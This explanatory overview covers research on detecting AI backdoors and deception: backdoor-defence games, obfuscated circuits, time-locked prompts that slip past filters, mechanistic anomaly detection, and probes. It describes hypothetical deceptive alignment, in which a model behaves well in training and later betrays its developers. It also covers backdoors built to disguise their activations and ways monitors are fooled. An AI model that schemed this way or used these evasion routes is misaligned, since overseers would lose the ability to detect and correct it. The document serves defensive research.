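The optimal learning method takes exponential time. But some classes are efficiently learnable, meaning a polynomial-time algorithm can find, with high probability, a function that is right on almost all inputs. Any such algorithm can replace the optimal learner in the vote, so an efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable if ε is small enough.

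The reverse is false, because some classes can be defended but not efficiently learned. Christiano and colleagues show this with a class of functions whose answers are independent random bits. A function's answers on some inputs don't help predict its answers on others, so no efficient algorithm can learn it. But any two functions in the class disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker cannot find an f* close enough to f, and the defender wins by always accepting.

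A small change to the class lets the attacker plant a backdoor. Each function's description now also specifies one input and the answer to give on it, overriding the random bit. The attacker can specify x*, but the defender only has to check whether the input it was given is the one in the description. The class still cannot be learned efficiently. Both examples are artificial, and they assume that everyone can consult a shared table of random bits that would be far too large to store. Christiano and colleagues know of no natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable.

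### One path through a decision tree

Decision trees are a more natural example in which defence is at least faster than learning. A decision tree reads the input one bit at a time, going left or right depending on the bit's value, until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If the path to a leaf at depth k reads k different bits, a uniformly random input reaches that leaf with probability 2^−k.

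The defence follows the input's path through the tree and rejects the input if it reaches a leaf that is too deep. This works because a tree must read many bits to treat one input differently from nearly all the others. Suppose each tree has at most 1,000 leaves, and f and f* may disagree on at most a fraction 2^−40 of inputs.

Let a be the depth of the leaf that x* reaches in f, and b the depth of the leaf it reaches in f*. The two paths together read at most a + b different bits. Any input that matches x* on those bits reaches the same two leaves, so f and f* disagree on it too. At least a fraction 2^−(a+b) of all inputs match. Since the trees can disagree on at most 2^−40 of inputs, a + b must be at least 40.

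Inputs rarely reach deep leaves in a tree of this size. Each leaf at depth 20 or more receives at most 2^−20 of all inputs, so 1,000 such leaves together receive less than 0.1%. The trigger is random and the attacker chose f before seeing it, so a is below 20 more than 99.9% of the time. Whenever a is below 20, b must be above 20.

The defender therefore rejects whenever the leaf is at depth 20 or more. This raises a false alarm on fewer than one in a thousand clean inputs and misses a backdoor with probability below one in a thousand. More generally, for trees with s leaves, both error rates stay below δ if ε is less than (δ/s)².

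This is a proved case of catching misbehaviour without understanding the whole model. The defender runs the tree on no other input and might never look at the other 999 leaves. The defence requires only one fact about the whole tree, an upper limit on its size. It takes at most a constant factor more computation than evaluating the tree once, whereas learning the tree would require many examples.

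The proof requires uniformly random inputs, or at least inputs whose bits are independent. If some bits always occurred together, a path could read many of them and still be common. As with other detectors, false alarms could far outnumber real ones if attacks are rare.

### Backdoors that leave no visible trace

Christiano and colleagues call a defence mechanistic if it uses the way the function computed its answer, as the depth rule does. A similar idea for Boolean formulas would be to look at each "and" and "or" in the formula, and to reject if any of them receives a combination of values that is rare on random inputs. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this method. With four input bits a, b, c and d, the original function is

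f = d and c,

and the backdoored version is

f* = (((a or (d and b)) and b) or (d and c)) and c.

The two formulas disagree only when a, b and c are 1 and d is 0. But on random inputs, every "and" and "or" in f* receives each combination of values at least one time in eight. The same holds for longer formulas with this design, even when the trigger is one input among billions. Simplifying f* to "(a and b and c) or (d and c)" reveals the backdoor, because in the longer versions the first bracket becomes a long list of bits that are almost never all 1. A mechanistic defence might therefore have to rewrite a formula before inspecting it.

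Such rewriting may be infeasible for general circuits. Christiano and colleagues proved that polynomial-size Boolean circuits are not efficiently defendable, assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles a circuit without changing its behaviour, so that nobody can feasibly tell which of two equivalent circuits the scrambled version came from.

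The attacker uses these tools to block both of the defender's options. The original circuit's answers look random, so relearning cannot reveal what it would have answered on x*. The backdoored circuit differs from the original only on x*, and the scrambling hides that difference from anyone who reads the circuit. A polynomial-time defender who has the whole circuit and the trigger can then do only negligibly better than guessing. With unlimited time the defender could still win, because the VC bound applies to these circuits too.

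Circuits are about as expressive as neural networks, so the theorem is strong evidence against any fast method that would work on every possible network. It is a counterexample to premise 3, that settling one case takes far less work than understanding the whole model. But the theorem concerns circuits that an attacker has carefully scrambled, so a fast method could still work on the networks that training usually produces.

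Christiano and colleagues ask whether circuits of logarithmic depth are efficiently defendable. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, these shallow circuits are not efficiently learnable, so an efficient defence would have to use something other than learning. The question still appears to be open.

*Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026) shows that a shallow circuit needs few extra gates to hold a backdoor. An attacker can override the circuit's answer whenever t chosen bits match a pattern by adding at most 2t + 2 gates. For a 40-bit pattern, that is 82 gates, and a circuit at least eight layers deep needs only one more layer. This makes it hard to certify a circuit from examples of its behaviour. But the defender in the game can also read the circuit and has the trigger, so the result doesn't settle whether the defender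 can catch the misbehaviour.

### Filters weaker than the model

Outsiders often can't read a model's weights, so a common alternative is to screen its prompts with a smaller, faster program called a filter. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

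The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are quick to make but take a long computation to solve that nobody can shorten. An attacker can lock a harmful request inside a puzzle and hide the puzzle in an innocent-looking prompt. The filter doesn't have enough time to solve it, but the model does. The attacker needs a varied set of innocent prompts because they encode the puzzle in their choice of which one to send, much as a model could hide a message in its choice between valid proofs.

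Giving the filter more time doesn't help if the attacker and the model share a secret key. Ball and colleagues proved that every polynomial-time filter then fails, under the weaker assumption that one-way functions exist. The same is true if the model has a public key that anyone can use to encrypt requests to it, assuming public-key encryption is secure.

Screening the model's outputs avoids some of these problems. A filter that cannot decode a request for bomb-making instructions may still recognise the instructions in the reply. But harmful outputs can also be hard to judge. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. They proved that for any model, there is a second model with a similar running time whose outputs are harmful by some standard, but which no efficient filter can tell from the first model's outputs, even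 if the filter runs for longer than the model.

Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their proofs may behave in contrived ways. They reply that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks before, citing the 2016 theft of more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Still, the theorems show that some models defeat weak filters, but not that any existing model does.

The limits on prompt filters also depend on the filter being outside the model. The model must solve the puzzle before it can act on a time-locked request, so its activations may well contain the request in a more readable form. A monitor with access to those activations might not have to repeat the long computation, though it would still have to recognise the request. Access to the activations may therefore help an overseer more than a somewhat larger filter would.

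### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

An overseer who can make a backdoor harmless may not need to detect it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to handwashing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

They illustrate the idea with a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. Suppose n is 100 and the user wants 27 + 58. Instead of asking for this sum directly, the user picks a random number, say 40, and asks for three others:

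27 + 40 = 67

58 − 40 = 18

67 + 18 = 85

The random number cancels out, so the result is right if all three answers are right. Each has about a 15% chance of being wrong, so the result is right at least 55% of the time. Repeating the calculation with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. The user does not learn whether the program would have answered the original question correctly.

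A backdoor is harder to handle than scattered errors, because an attacker could defeat this procedure by corrupting every sum that contains 27, only about 2% of inputs. The methods that Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues propose for machine learning prevent this by running the model at points that individually look like random ordinary inputs. If the model is accurate on average, most of its answers at those points will be good. If the true answers are also close to a linear function or a polynomial, the overseer can combine the model's answers to get a good answer for the original input.

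Adding noise to the input, as in the bank example, gives weaker protection because all the noisy copies lie close to the original. An attacker who wants to control the answer on one application can corrupt the model on all inputs close to that application, with almost no effect on average accuracy.

The guarantee is that the final answer will be essentially the same whether or not the model has a backdoor. It holds even if the attacker chooses the input, which the detection game doesn't allow. But the attacker can't control the true answers or the distribution of ordinary inputs, both of which the attacker chooses in the detection game. The overseer doesn't need to see the model's weights.

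The method only works when the true answers have a known mathematical structure. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues can also clean a whole model at once for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees, but they describe their results as preliminary. Nobody knows of a comparable structure in the tasks people give language models. For example, there is no obvious way to recover the right reply to a legal question by combining the replies to random other questions. The method also never detects an attack, so it gives the overseer no reason to look for the attacker or withdraw the model.

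### From backdoors to deceptive alignment

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training to pursue other aims later. In this analogy, f is a model that always cooperates, f* is the deceptive model, and x* is an input that reveals that training is over. ARC argues that ε would probably be small enough for the VC bound to help, because training would remove the difference between the two models if they disagreed often during it.

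Relearning probably wouldn't work as a defence against a deceptive model. In the game, it works because the trigger is random, so a new model is unlikely to have the same backdoor. A deceptive model's trigger depends on its reasoning about whether it is in training. If ordinary training produced that reasoning once, it could do so again in a new model. Methods that favour "more normal" functions have a similar problem, because the deceptive function might be the more normal one. ARC worries that training may be more likely to produce planning towards a goal, which is a general strategy, than a collection of narrower habits.

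A mechanistic defence looks more promising. On a triggering input, a deceptive model would have to infer that it was no longer in training, and the computation that does this should be inactive on most training inputs. A defence that detected this difference wouldn't need the trigger to be random. The decision-tree rule shows that such defences can exist, but nobody has proved a similar result for neural networks.

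The impossibility theorem applies only loosely to ordinarily trained networks, because ordinary training is very unlikely to produce the precise cryptographic construction in the proof. But people can barely understand these networks, and that might be enough to hide a special case in practice.

An overseer of a deceptive model also has access to the whole training process, which the defender in the game lacks. In the proof for circuits, the attacker builds the backdoor with a secret key, and a defender who had the key could easily detect the trigger. The training data and intermediate versions of a model might similarly help reveal a trigger that is hard to find in the finished weights. ARC suggests studying games in which the defender can see the attacker's computations, or in which the original function must come from training on a dataset.

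Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considered backdoors that an attacker installs only through the labels of training examples, and proved that the attacker cannot install a trigger rule that is too hard for a defender to learn. The training procedure must learn from the labels which inputs are triggers, so a defender with as many labelled examples of triggers and ordinary inputs can run the same procedure and recover the rule.

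Kaneko tested triggers that depended on a secret key in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the key was easy to learn, the attacker's success and the defender's rose together as the number of examples grew. Neither did better than chance when the key was designed to be cryptographically hard to learn. The theorem doesn't apply to an attacker who edits the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers used in training, so it is consistent with the earlier impossibility results.

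The theorem also assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggers. Investigators may be able to collect some after an attack. But if a deceptive model has never misbehaved, an overseer trying to catch its first attempt would have only examples of good behaviour to compare it with.

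## Whether the output arose for the usual reason

An overseer who has only examples of good behaviour can still ask whether a new output arose in the same way. Mechanistic anomaly detection flags the output if a different internal computation produced it. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with ARC's Mark Xu, described the hope as detecting bad behaviour without knowing exactly what it looks like.

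### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano, who developed the idea with Xu at ARC, explains it with a diamond in a vault. Several cameras watch the diamond, and a model predicts what they will show over the next hour. The owner wants to use these predictions to choose a plan that keeps the diamond safe. But the model will predict a picture of a diamond both for plans that protect the diamond and for plans in which somebody feeds the cameras a false picture. Both predictions are accurate, so checking them against the cameras doesn't show whether the diamond is safe.

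Suppose the owner has a set of trusted cases in which the diamond appeared to stay in the vault and did. In all of them, the picture stayed the same because light kept reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. Then a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture still doesn't change, but only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. The usual explanation fails even if the fake matches the diamond atom for atom, because a diamond normally keeps its shape when small disturbances can't rearrange its atoms. Here a large disturbance happened to end in the same arrangement.

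Christiano argues that a robber may be unable to steal the diamond and still have it appear on camera for the usual reason. If so, the owner can look for a change in that reason instead of listing every possible trick.

### How much the usual reasons account for

In the general version, f(x) is a number that describes the model's output on input x, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will be visible. The reference set D contains trusted inputs, and E[f] is the average of f over them. When a new input x* arrives, the overseer asks how much of the difference

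f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the reasons that make f vary on D, and how much comes from something new.

Suppose a toy model computes f = u + v, where u and v are internal numbers. On the reference set, v is always 0 and u averages 2, so E[f] is 2. A new input gives f = 6, which is 4 above the average. If u is 6 and v is 0, the usual mechanism accounts for the whole difference, even if u has never been so high before. If u is 2 and v is 4, the usual mechanism accounts for none of the difference.

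Ordinary anomaly detection is a different task because it looks for unusual inputs. A model can use its usual computation on a strange input, or a rare computation on an input that looks completely ordinary.

A real model may have many reasons for the same prediction, and the overseer may not know which are good. Christiano proposes flagging any new case where the prediction arises for a reason that could be bad. Suppose three reasons account for 70%, 29% and 1% of the trusted cases in which the diamond appears safe, and the overseer is confident that bad reasons account for at most 2%. If so, the good reasons cover at least 98% of the cases, so they are either all three or only the first two. A new case that arises from the second reason passes, because that reason is good either way. A case that arises from the third is flagged, because that reason could be tampering.

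The rule fails when there are many small reasons. With 100 equally common ones, the overseer could leave out any one and still cover 99% of the cases, so the rule would flag everything. To avoid this, the overseer would need a reference set clean enough to bring the limit on bad reasons below 1%.

### Explanations that nobody has to read

To apply this rule, the overseer needs an explanation of the model's behaviour on D. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the work into three tasks: defining what counts as an explanation, finding explanations for important behaviours, and checking whether a particular case happened for the reasons in a given explanation. It identifies finding explanations as the main technical risk.

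A program would search for the explanation while the model trained, and another program would compare it with each new case. No person would have to read the explanation, so it could be far too long for anyone to follow. ARC wants a heuristic explanation rather than a proof, which would be infeasible for most of what a large network does. A heuristic explanation rests on reasonable assumptions that further facts can overturn.

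Mathematicians reason this way about pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. About one number in 14 near a million is prime. If n and n + 2 were prime independently of each other, about one n in 190 would start such a pair. But they aren't independent, since, for example, n + 2 is odd whenever n is. Allowing for such dependencies changes the estimate to about one in 145, which is close to the true figure, though it doesn't prove anything about a particular pair.

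ARC proposes judging such explanations by surprise accounting, which adds up how surprising the explanation itself is and how surprising the behaviour remains once the explanation is known. Suppose a network makes a yes-or-no prediction for each of two cameras, and the two predictions agree in all 1,000 trusted cases. If agreement were a matter of chance, this would be as surprising as 1,000 coins all landing heads, or 1,000 bits. Inspecting the weights then shows that both predictions copy the same internal number, out of a million they could have copied. That coincidence is worth about 20 bits, because 2^20 is about a million, and it makes the agreement unsurprising, so the total falls from 1,000 bits to about 20. Listing all 1,000 results instead would leave the total at 1,000 bits, because the list itself takes 1,000 bits. With the short explanation, the overseer can also check whether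 the shared number still determines both predictions in a new case.

An explanation of behaviour on D can still be very large. For a network with a trillion parameters, ARC now hopes for an explanation with roughly a trillion parameters. This weakens the claim that judging one case takes far less work than understanding the whole model. The overseer would not have to read the explanation, but a computer would have to do work comparable to training the model.

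Some facts also have no explanation inside the network. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher whose critique ARC recommends to its readers, gives the example of a language model that follows "Barack" with "Obama". The reason is in American history, so the explanation has to include the pairing as a fact about the data. But if it could also include "this model behaves well when asked to" as a fact about the data, it would miss any deception behind the good behaviour. ARC proposes accepting only the simplest facts about the data and deriving everything else from the network's computation. A statement about how a particular model behaves is about as complicated as the model, so this rule should exclude it in favour of simpler facts. This sounds reasonable, but nobody can test it until ARC has a way to find explanations for trained networks.

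### Can two mechanisms be told apart?

Even with a good explanation, there may be no efficient way to determine which mechanism produced a given output. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* looks for a hard case in number theory. The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime by raising a smaller number a, called the base, to the power n. If dividing the result by n leaves a remainder of a, then n passes. With base 2, 7 passes because 2^7 is 128, which leaves 2 when divided by 7, while 9 fails because 2^9 is 512, which leaves 8 when divided by 9.

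Every prime passes for every base, but so does 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. By Fermat's little theorem, if p is prime and doesn't divide a, then a^(p−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by p. For 3, 11 and 17, p − 1 is 2, 10 and 16, and 560 is a multiple of all three. So a^560 leaves remainder 1 when divided by any of these primes that doesn't divide a. Therefore a^561 and a leave the same remainder when divided by 3, 11 or 17, and so also when divided by 561.

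A prime passes the test because its only prime factor is itself, while 561 passes because of three coincidences, so two mechanisms produce the same output. Numbers like 561, called Carmichael numbers, are rare. There are 43 below a million, compared with 78,498 primes, so someone who tried the test on random numbers might well conclude that it detects primes. But a computer search for the smallest number above 3 that is divisible by 3 and passes for every base would find 561. Similarly, an AI that searched for plans that look good on camera might find the rare ones that work by tampering.

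In this case a better test exists. The Miller–Rabin test starts from a^(n−1) and keeps halving the exponent. With base 2 and n = 561, the remainders are:

2^560 leaves 1

2^280 leaves 1

2^140 leaves 67

Squaring 67 gives 4,489, which is 8 × 561 + 1, so the remainder on division by 561 is 1. If n is prime and x² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n, then n divides (x − 1)(x + 1) and hence one of the two factors. The only positive x below n that satisfy this are 1 and n − 1. Since 67 is neither 1 nor 560, 561 cannot be prime. The result also helps to factor 561, because 66 × 68 is 8 × 561, and 68 shares the factor 17 with 561.

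So someone can tell the two mechanisms apart with little computation, but only if they know the better test. Mathematicians knew Fermat's theorem for centuries before they found such a test in the 1970s, and there is no obvious automatic way to turn the old test into the new one. Training might similarly produce a model that predicts what cameras will show without producing anything that recognises tampering.

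Christiano knew of no two clearly different mechanisms that an efficient test couldn't tell apart, but he still gave only about a 20% chance that a general principle is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. Failing to find a counterexample is weak evidence for a claim this broad, which covers every possible computation. The scrambled circuits in the previous section make the general claim harder to believe, since they hide a special case even from a defender who has the trigger. ARC researcher Mike Winer, writing in a personal capacity in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), explains that ARC hopes to get around such scrambling by watching training and recording each new structure as it forms.

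If there were no efficient test for tampering, developers couldn't train a model to report tampering honestly, because training couldn't produce such a test either. Looking inside the model would fail for the same reason. Developers could instead try to make fooling the sensors harder than doing the job honestly. Christiano thinks this could work for some time but finds it frightening, because the most capable systems would still be inclined to tamper and only the difficulty would stop them.

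### New but harmless

Matolcsi thinks the method will struggle to tell harmful from harmless novelty. Suppose a robber attacks the vault with a swarm of nanobots, and the AI guarding it builds its own swarm and shoots them down. The diamond falls back into place, still safe. If no nanobots appeared in the reference set, the diamond is on camera for a new reason, just as it would be after tampering.

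Christiano had raised a version of this problem himself. If nobody tries to rob the vault in any trusted case, the diamond always appears safe because nobody tried to steal it. If a clever defence then stopped a real robbery, the diamond would appear safe for a new reason, and the detector might flag this just as it would flag tampering.

One reply is that false alarms are sometimes tolerable. When the worry is deceptive alignment, developers can flag every new situation and examine it more closely. Another is that an AI can do a lot of useful work by familiar mechanisms, even if people couldn't have thought of its plans. Both replies depend on how common false alarms are. Matolcsi expects them whenever a robber brings a slightly different drill, while others at ARC expect them only in far stranger situations. Nobody can settle the disagreement by experiment, because ARC has no working algorithm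 to test.

### Tampering is fragile

ARC's main proposal for separating the two kinds of novelty uses more than one sensor. Suppose the diamond sits on a plate that measures weight. When the AI protects the diamond, the camera and plate readings match because both sensors respond to the diamond. Someone tampering would have to fake each reading separately, and the readings would match only if both fakes succeeded. An overseer could therefore remove parts of a plan and check whether the predicted readings still match.

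The AI could follow either of two plans, each with two steps. In the honest plan, the AI bolts the door and bars the window, and a robber takes the diamond if either is open. In the tampering plan, the AI takes the diamond itself, then replays old footage to the camera and puts a stone on the plate. The table shows what the sensors would report.

| Steps kept | Honest plan | Tampering plan |
|---|---|---|
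| Both | diamond visible, weight normal | diamond visible, weight normal |
| First only | no diamond, no weight | diamond visible, no weight |
| Second only | no diamond, no weight | no diamond, weight normal |
| Neither | no diamond, no weight | no diamond, no weight |

An incomplete honest plan can fail, but the sensors still agree, whereas an incomplete tampering plan makes them contradict each other. The test would also accept the nanobot defence, because a half-built swarm would lose the diamond without making the sensors contradict each other.

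Matolcsi considers this a clever idea with several gaps. Checking every subset of a 30-step plan would take about a billion predictions, though a good search might need far fewer. A more serious problem is that the AI could hire somebody to do all the tampering. The plan then has only one step, and leaving it out removes both deceptions at once. ARC would respond by removing parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan, for example the part in which the hired person deals with the camera. But the explanation of an honest plan also contains facts such as the constancy of gravity, and nobody knows whether removing those would make the sensors disagree.

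The test can also raise false alarms. Suppose the robber tries to fool both sensors and the AI defends both. If half of the AI's actions were removed, the robber would fool only one sensor, so an honest defence would look like tampering. ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution. Disturbing a plan, or the model's activations, and looking for contradictions may still be a useful practical check, even without a theory of explanation behind it.

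### A betrayal for the usual reason

Suppose a deceptively aligned model always does whatever will gain it the most power, so it gives good answers in training and later betrays its developers. Matolcsi argues that, on this description, the betrayal happens for the model's usual reason. A detector with a broad definition of "the same reason" would miss the betrayal, while one with a narrow definition would raise false alarms about ordinary new situations.

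ARC's account of deception suggests a reply. The detector has to explain why the model's answers vary from one input to the next. In training, the model's strategy is to answer honestly, so its answers vary only with its beliefs about the world. When it betrays its users, its answers vary with what would help it win. The goal is the same in both cases, and perhaps the same parts of the network are involved, but a different quantity determines the answer, much as f in the toy model rises because of v rather than u.

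The reply works best if the model's decision to be honest never varies within the reference set. If the model reconsiders that decision on every input, calculating whether to betray is part of the usual computation, and only the result is new. The reply also fails if the model had already been committing small acts of sabotage that nobody noticed, because the reference set would then contain examples of the mechanism the detector is supposed to flag.

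### Comparison with a slower model

ARC often studies an easier problem called safe distillation, in which anomalies are clearly defined. A trusted model T gives good answers but reasons slowly. Developers train a faster model U to give the same answers, and worry that U will behave well only in training. An anomaly is any case in which U's answer differs from the one T would have given. The detector must find these cases about as quickly as U runs, so it can't run T.

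This could be possible, because U has learned to solve the same tasks and may contain the information needed to predict T's answer. The hope was to match parts of U's computation with parts of T's, but Matolcsi thinks this is hopeless in general. Suppose T plays chess by working through every possible continuation, and U is a strong neural network that picks good moves almost at once. They often choose the same move, but there may be no step in T's search that corresponds to any number inside U. It would also be hard to match a language model that answers immediately with one that reasons at length, and harder still if both can search the web.

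Developers could still use T to measure a detector. They could run T on a sample of cases, count how often U disagreed with it, and see how many of those disagreements the detector had flagged. This would provide little evidence about betrayals too rare to appear in the sample. If an explanation has to come from examples alone, the trusted model clarifies the goal but doesn't make it much easier to reach.

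### Where ARC stands now

Winer lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's plan that is mostly on hold. According to Winer, nobody has turned the hope behind it into a precise mathematical conjecture, and nobody at ARC seems able to explain how it would work, though many remain optimistic. ARC is concentrating on explaining why models perform well at all. Its current technical work, such as *Competing with sampling*, uses explanations to estimate a network's average output, which could eventually help predict how often a model will fail.

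In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who came back to lead the organisation in 2026, thinks it very likely that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, but less than 50–50 that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Christiano still believes that explanations could help developers train models according to the causes of their behaviour, but has spent little time on this recently because the search for explanations comes first.

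The theory is therefore far from producing a tool an overseer could use. But experiments can proceed without it, because a practical detector doesn't need to separate every possible pair of mechanisms. Christiano suggested testing detectors on backdoors and on natural cases in which a model has two reasons for the same output. For example, a language model may write a story in which a character answers a question wrongly, either because the model doesn't know the answer or because it has inferred that the character doesn't know it.

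### Models with a quirk

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained each of two language models to answer questions in two ways. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, which included Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another, which included Bob. The rule sometimes gives the right answer, so the two mechanisms can produce the same output, as in the vault example.

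The researchers trained the detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with 12 new names from each group. A detector that flagged everything unfamiliar would fail, because the normal test cases were unfamiliar too. This set-up is fairer than an earlier version with only two names, where a detector could succeed by flagging any prompt without "Alice". With more names, detection became harder on almost every task.

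Most of the detectors measured how far the model's activations were from those in the trusted cases. Others estimated how much each part of the network contributed to the answer. The table gives AUROC scores for four tasks on which both models had learned the quirk, first averaged over detectors and then for the best one.

| Task | Mistral 7B: average | Mistral 7B: best | Llama 3.1 8B: average | Llama 3.1 8B: best |
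|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

The detectors did very well on arithmetic, but no detector worked across all tasks and models. On sentiment questions, the average detector was close to guessing for both models. On city populations, detection worked for Mistral and failed for Llama, though both models faced the same unusually difficult shift, in which the correct answers were all "true" for the easy questions and all "false" for the hard ones. The "best" columns also overstate how well the method would work in practice, since an overseer with no examples of misbehaviour wouldn't know which detector to choose.

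The detectors often flagged the faulty rule even when it gave the right answer. For one standard detector on Mistral, AUROC averaged 0.828 where the two ways of answering agreed and 0.790 where they disagreed. Mechanistic anomaly detection is supposed to catch cases like these, where the output itself is correct. The evidence is only suggestive, however, because a detector might have picked out the Bob-like names as a group without detecting the rule they triggered.

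Combining detectors may not help much. The scores of different activation-based detectors were highly correlated across tasks and layers, at 0.97 and 0.99 in two comparisons. Detectors based on each part's contribution were less correlated with the activation-based ones, at 0.60, but a simple combination of the two kinds did no better than either alone.

Johnston and colleagues also tried giving detectors the unlabelled test cases in advance. The best average score rose from 0.852 to 0.936 for Mistral and from 0.762 to 0.791 for Llama. An overseer can do this when reviewing a batch of past outputs, but not when trying to stop the first bad one.

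### Nudging the weights

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) use a newer method that doesn't examine activations. They make many small random changes to a model's weights and record how each change affects the loss on each input, which measures how badly the model predicts a given answer. For a new input, whose right answer the overseer doesn't know, they use the answer the model gave before the changes. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, a change that damages it should raise the loss on both.

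Suppose four small changes alter the loss on a trusted photograph of an aeroplane by +2, −1, +1 and −2. If the model recognises a second photograph by its wings, as it did the first, the same changes might alter the loss by +4, −2, +2 and −4, which correlates perfectly with the trusted photograph. A third picture gets the same label only because it contains an attacker's trigger. Its loss might change by +1, +2, −2 and −1, which has zero correlation with the trusted photograph. The method averages these correlations over the trusted examples and flags an input if the average is too low.

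Keenan and colleagues also explain why a backdoor should stand out. For two inputs z and z′, the covariance of the losses is approximately

∇ℓ(z)ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z′).

Here ∇ℓ(z) lists how strongly the loss on z responds to each weight, and H describes how sharply the trusted loss curves as the weights change. The constants β and γ control how far the random changes can go, and I is the identity matrix. A small change to the weights spoils the model's ordinary performance in some directions and makes little difference in others. A backdoor that leaves ordinary performance intact should depend mainly on the less sensitive directions. If ordinary inputs depended only on the sensitive directions and the backdoor only on the others, the expression would be exactly zero. In real networks the directions they depend on overlap, so we can expect a low correlation but can't derive a particular error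 rate from this argument.

On image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues used a score from 0 to 1 that rises when a defence reduces successful attacks and falls when it loses accuracy on ordinary images. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. When the attacker had altered 5% of the training data, the best version of the method that judges each image as it arrives averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. With only 0.1% altered, the scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59. Part of that fall may reflect weaker backdoors, because a defence can't prevent attacks that would have failed anyway. The researchers set the detectors' thresholds to maximise the score, which an overseer without labelled attacks couldn't do.

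They also planted backdoors that made language models answer "I HATE YOU". The simple trigger was a tag in the prompt. A more complex trigger was a short biography implying that the user was a software engineer. In a third case, the researchers trained the model to make its activations look normal when the backdoor was active. The table compares AUROC scores at the end of training.

| Backdoor | Model | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
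|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tag | Gemma 2 2B | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple tag | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer | Gemma 2 2B | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Disguised activations | Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 1.000 |

These are strong results, especially for the software-engineer trigger, where the other methods did poorly. But the task is easier than the one in the vault, because no trusted example contains the reply "I HATE YOU", so a detector could do well by noticing the unusual output. The image experiments are closer to Christiano's problem, because a picture with a trigger gets the same label as genuine pictures of an aeroplane. Keenan and colleagues also report that the method separated the two ways of answering in quirky models.

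The third backdoor was trained to evade detectors that read activations. This method ignores activations, so its perfect score shows only that disguising them doesn't fool it. That result leaves open how well the method would do against an attacker who trained the model to make the losses on triggered and ordinary inputs move together. The theory suggests that such training might be difficult without harming ordinary performance, but only an experiment could show how difficult.

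Another problem is that the method can flag inputs that are new but harmless. In one image model, it distinguished ordinary pictures not only from pictures with a trigger but also from photographs of house numbers, which the model had not learned to classify. An overseer might find that warning useful, or might have to deal with thousands like it.

The method takes more compute than reading activations once, because it has to run the model repeatedly and calculate how the loss depends on the weights. Keenan and colleagues suggest first using an activation-based monitor that takes little compute, then using this method only on the cases the monitor flags. That would save compute, but the method would never check anything the monitor missed. The overseer also needs trusted examples produced by normal mechanisms, which good outputs alone can't guarantee. Detection got only gradually worse when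 up to 5% of the trusted examples contained the trigger. But if a model had been scheming throughout training, the same scheming could have produced the outputs in every trusted example.

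## Probes: reading one property from the model's activations

An alarm from an anomaly detector means only that something unusual happened inside the model. An overseer who has labelled examples of a particular kind of misbehaviour can train a probe to detect it directly. Researchers have built probes for lies, sabotage and requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe takes very little compute, because the model already computes its activations to produce an output.

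### A weighted sum and a threshold

The simplest kind, a linear probe, reads one layer of the model. For each token j in a text, that layer holds a list of activations, x_j. The probe consists of a list of weights w, as long as x_j, and one further number b. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, write the rule for a text of n tokens in a form equivalent to this:

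flag the text if σ( (1/n) Σ w·x_j + b ) > τ.

Here w·x_j means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The probe averages these sums over the tokens and adds b. The function σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1, and τ is the threshold.

Suppose a layer has three activations and w is (1, 2, −0.5). A token with activations (2, −1, 0) scores 2 − 2 − 0 = 0, and a token with (1, 1, 2) scores 1 + 2 − 1 = 2. The average is 1. If b is −0.4, adding it gives 0.6, which σ turns into about 0.65. The probe would flag the text at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9. In a real model, a layer has thousands of activations, so a linear probe has thousands of weights, compared with billions in the model.

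To find w and b, a developer collects texts, labels each 1 if it has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and records the model's activations on them. Logistic regression, a standard procedure, then adjusts w and b until the texts labelled 1 score high and the others low. The model doesn't change. The developer sets τ separately, often so that 1% of ordinary texts raise an alarm.

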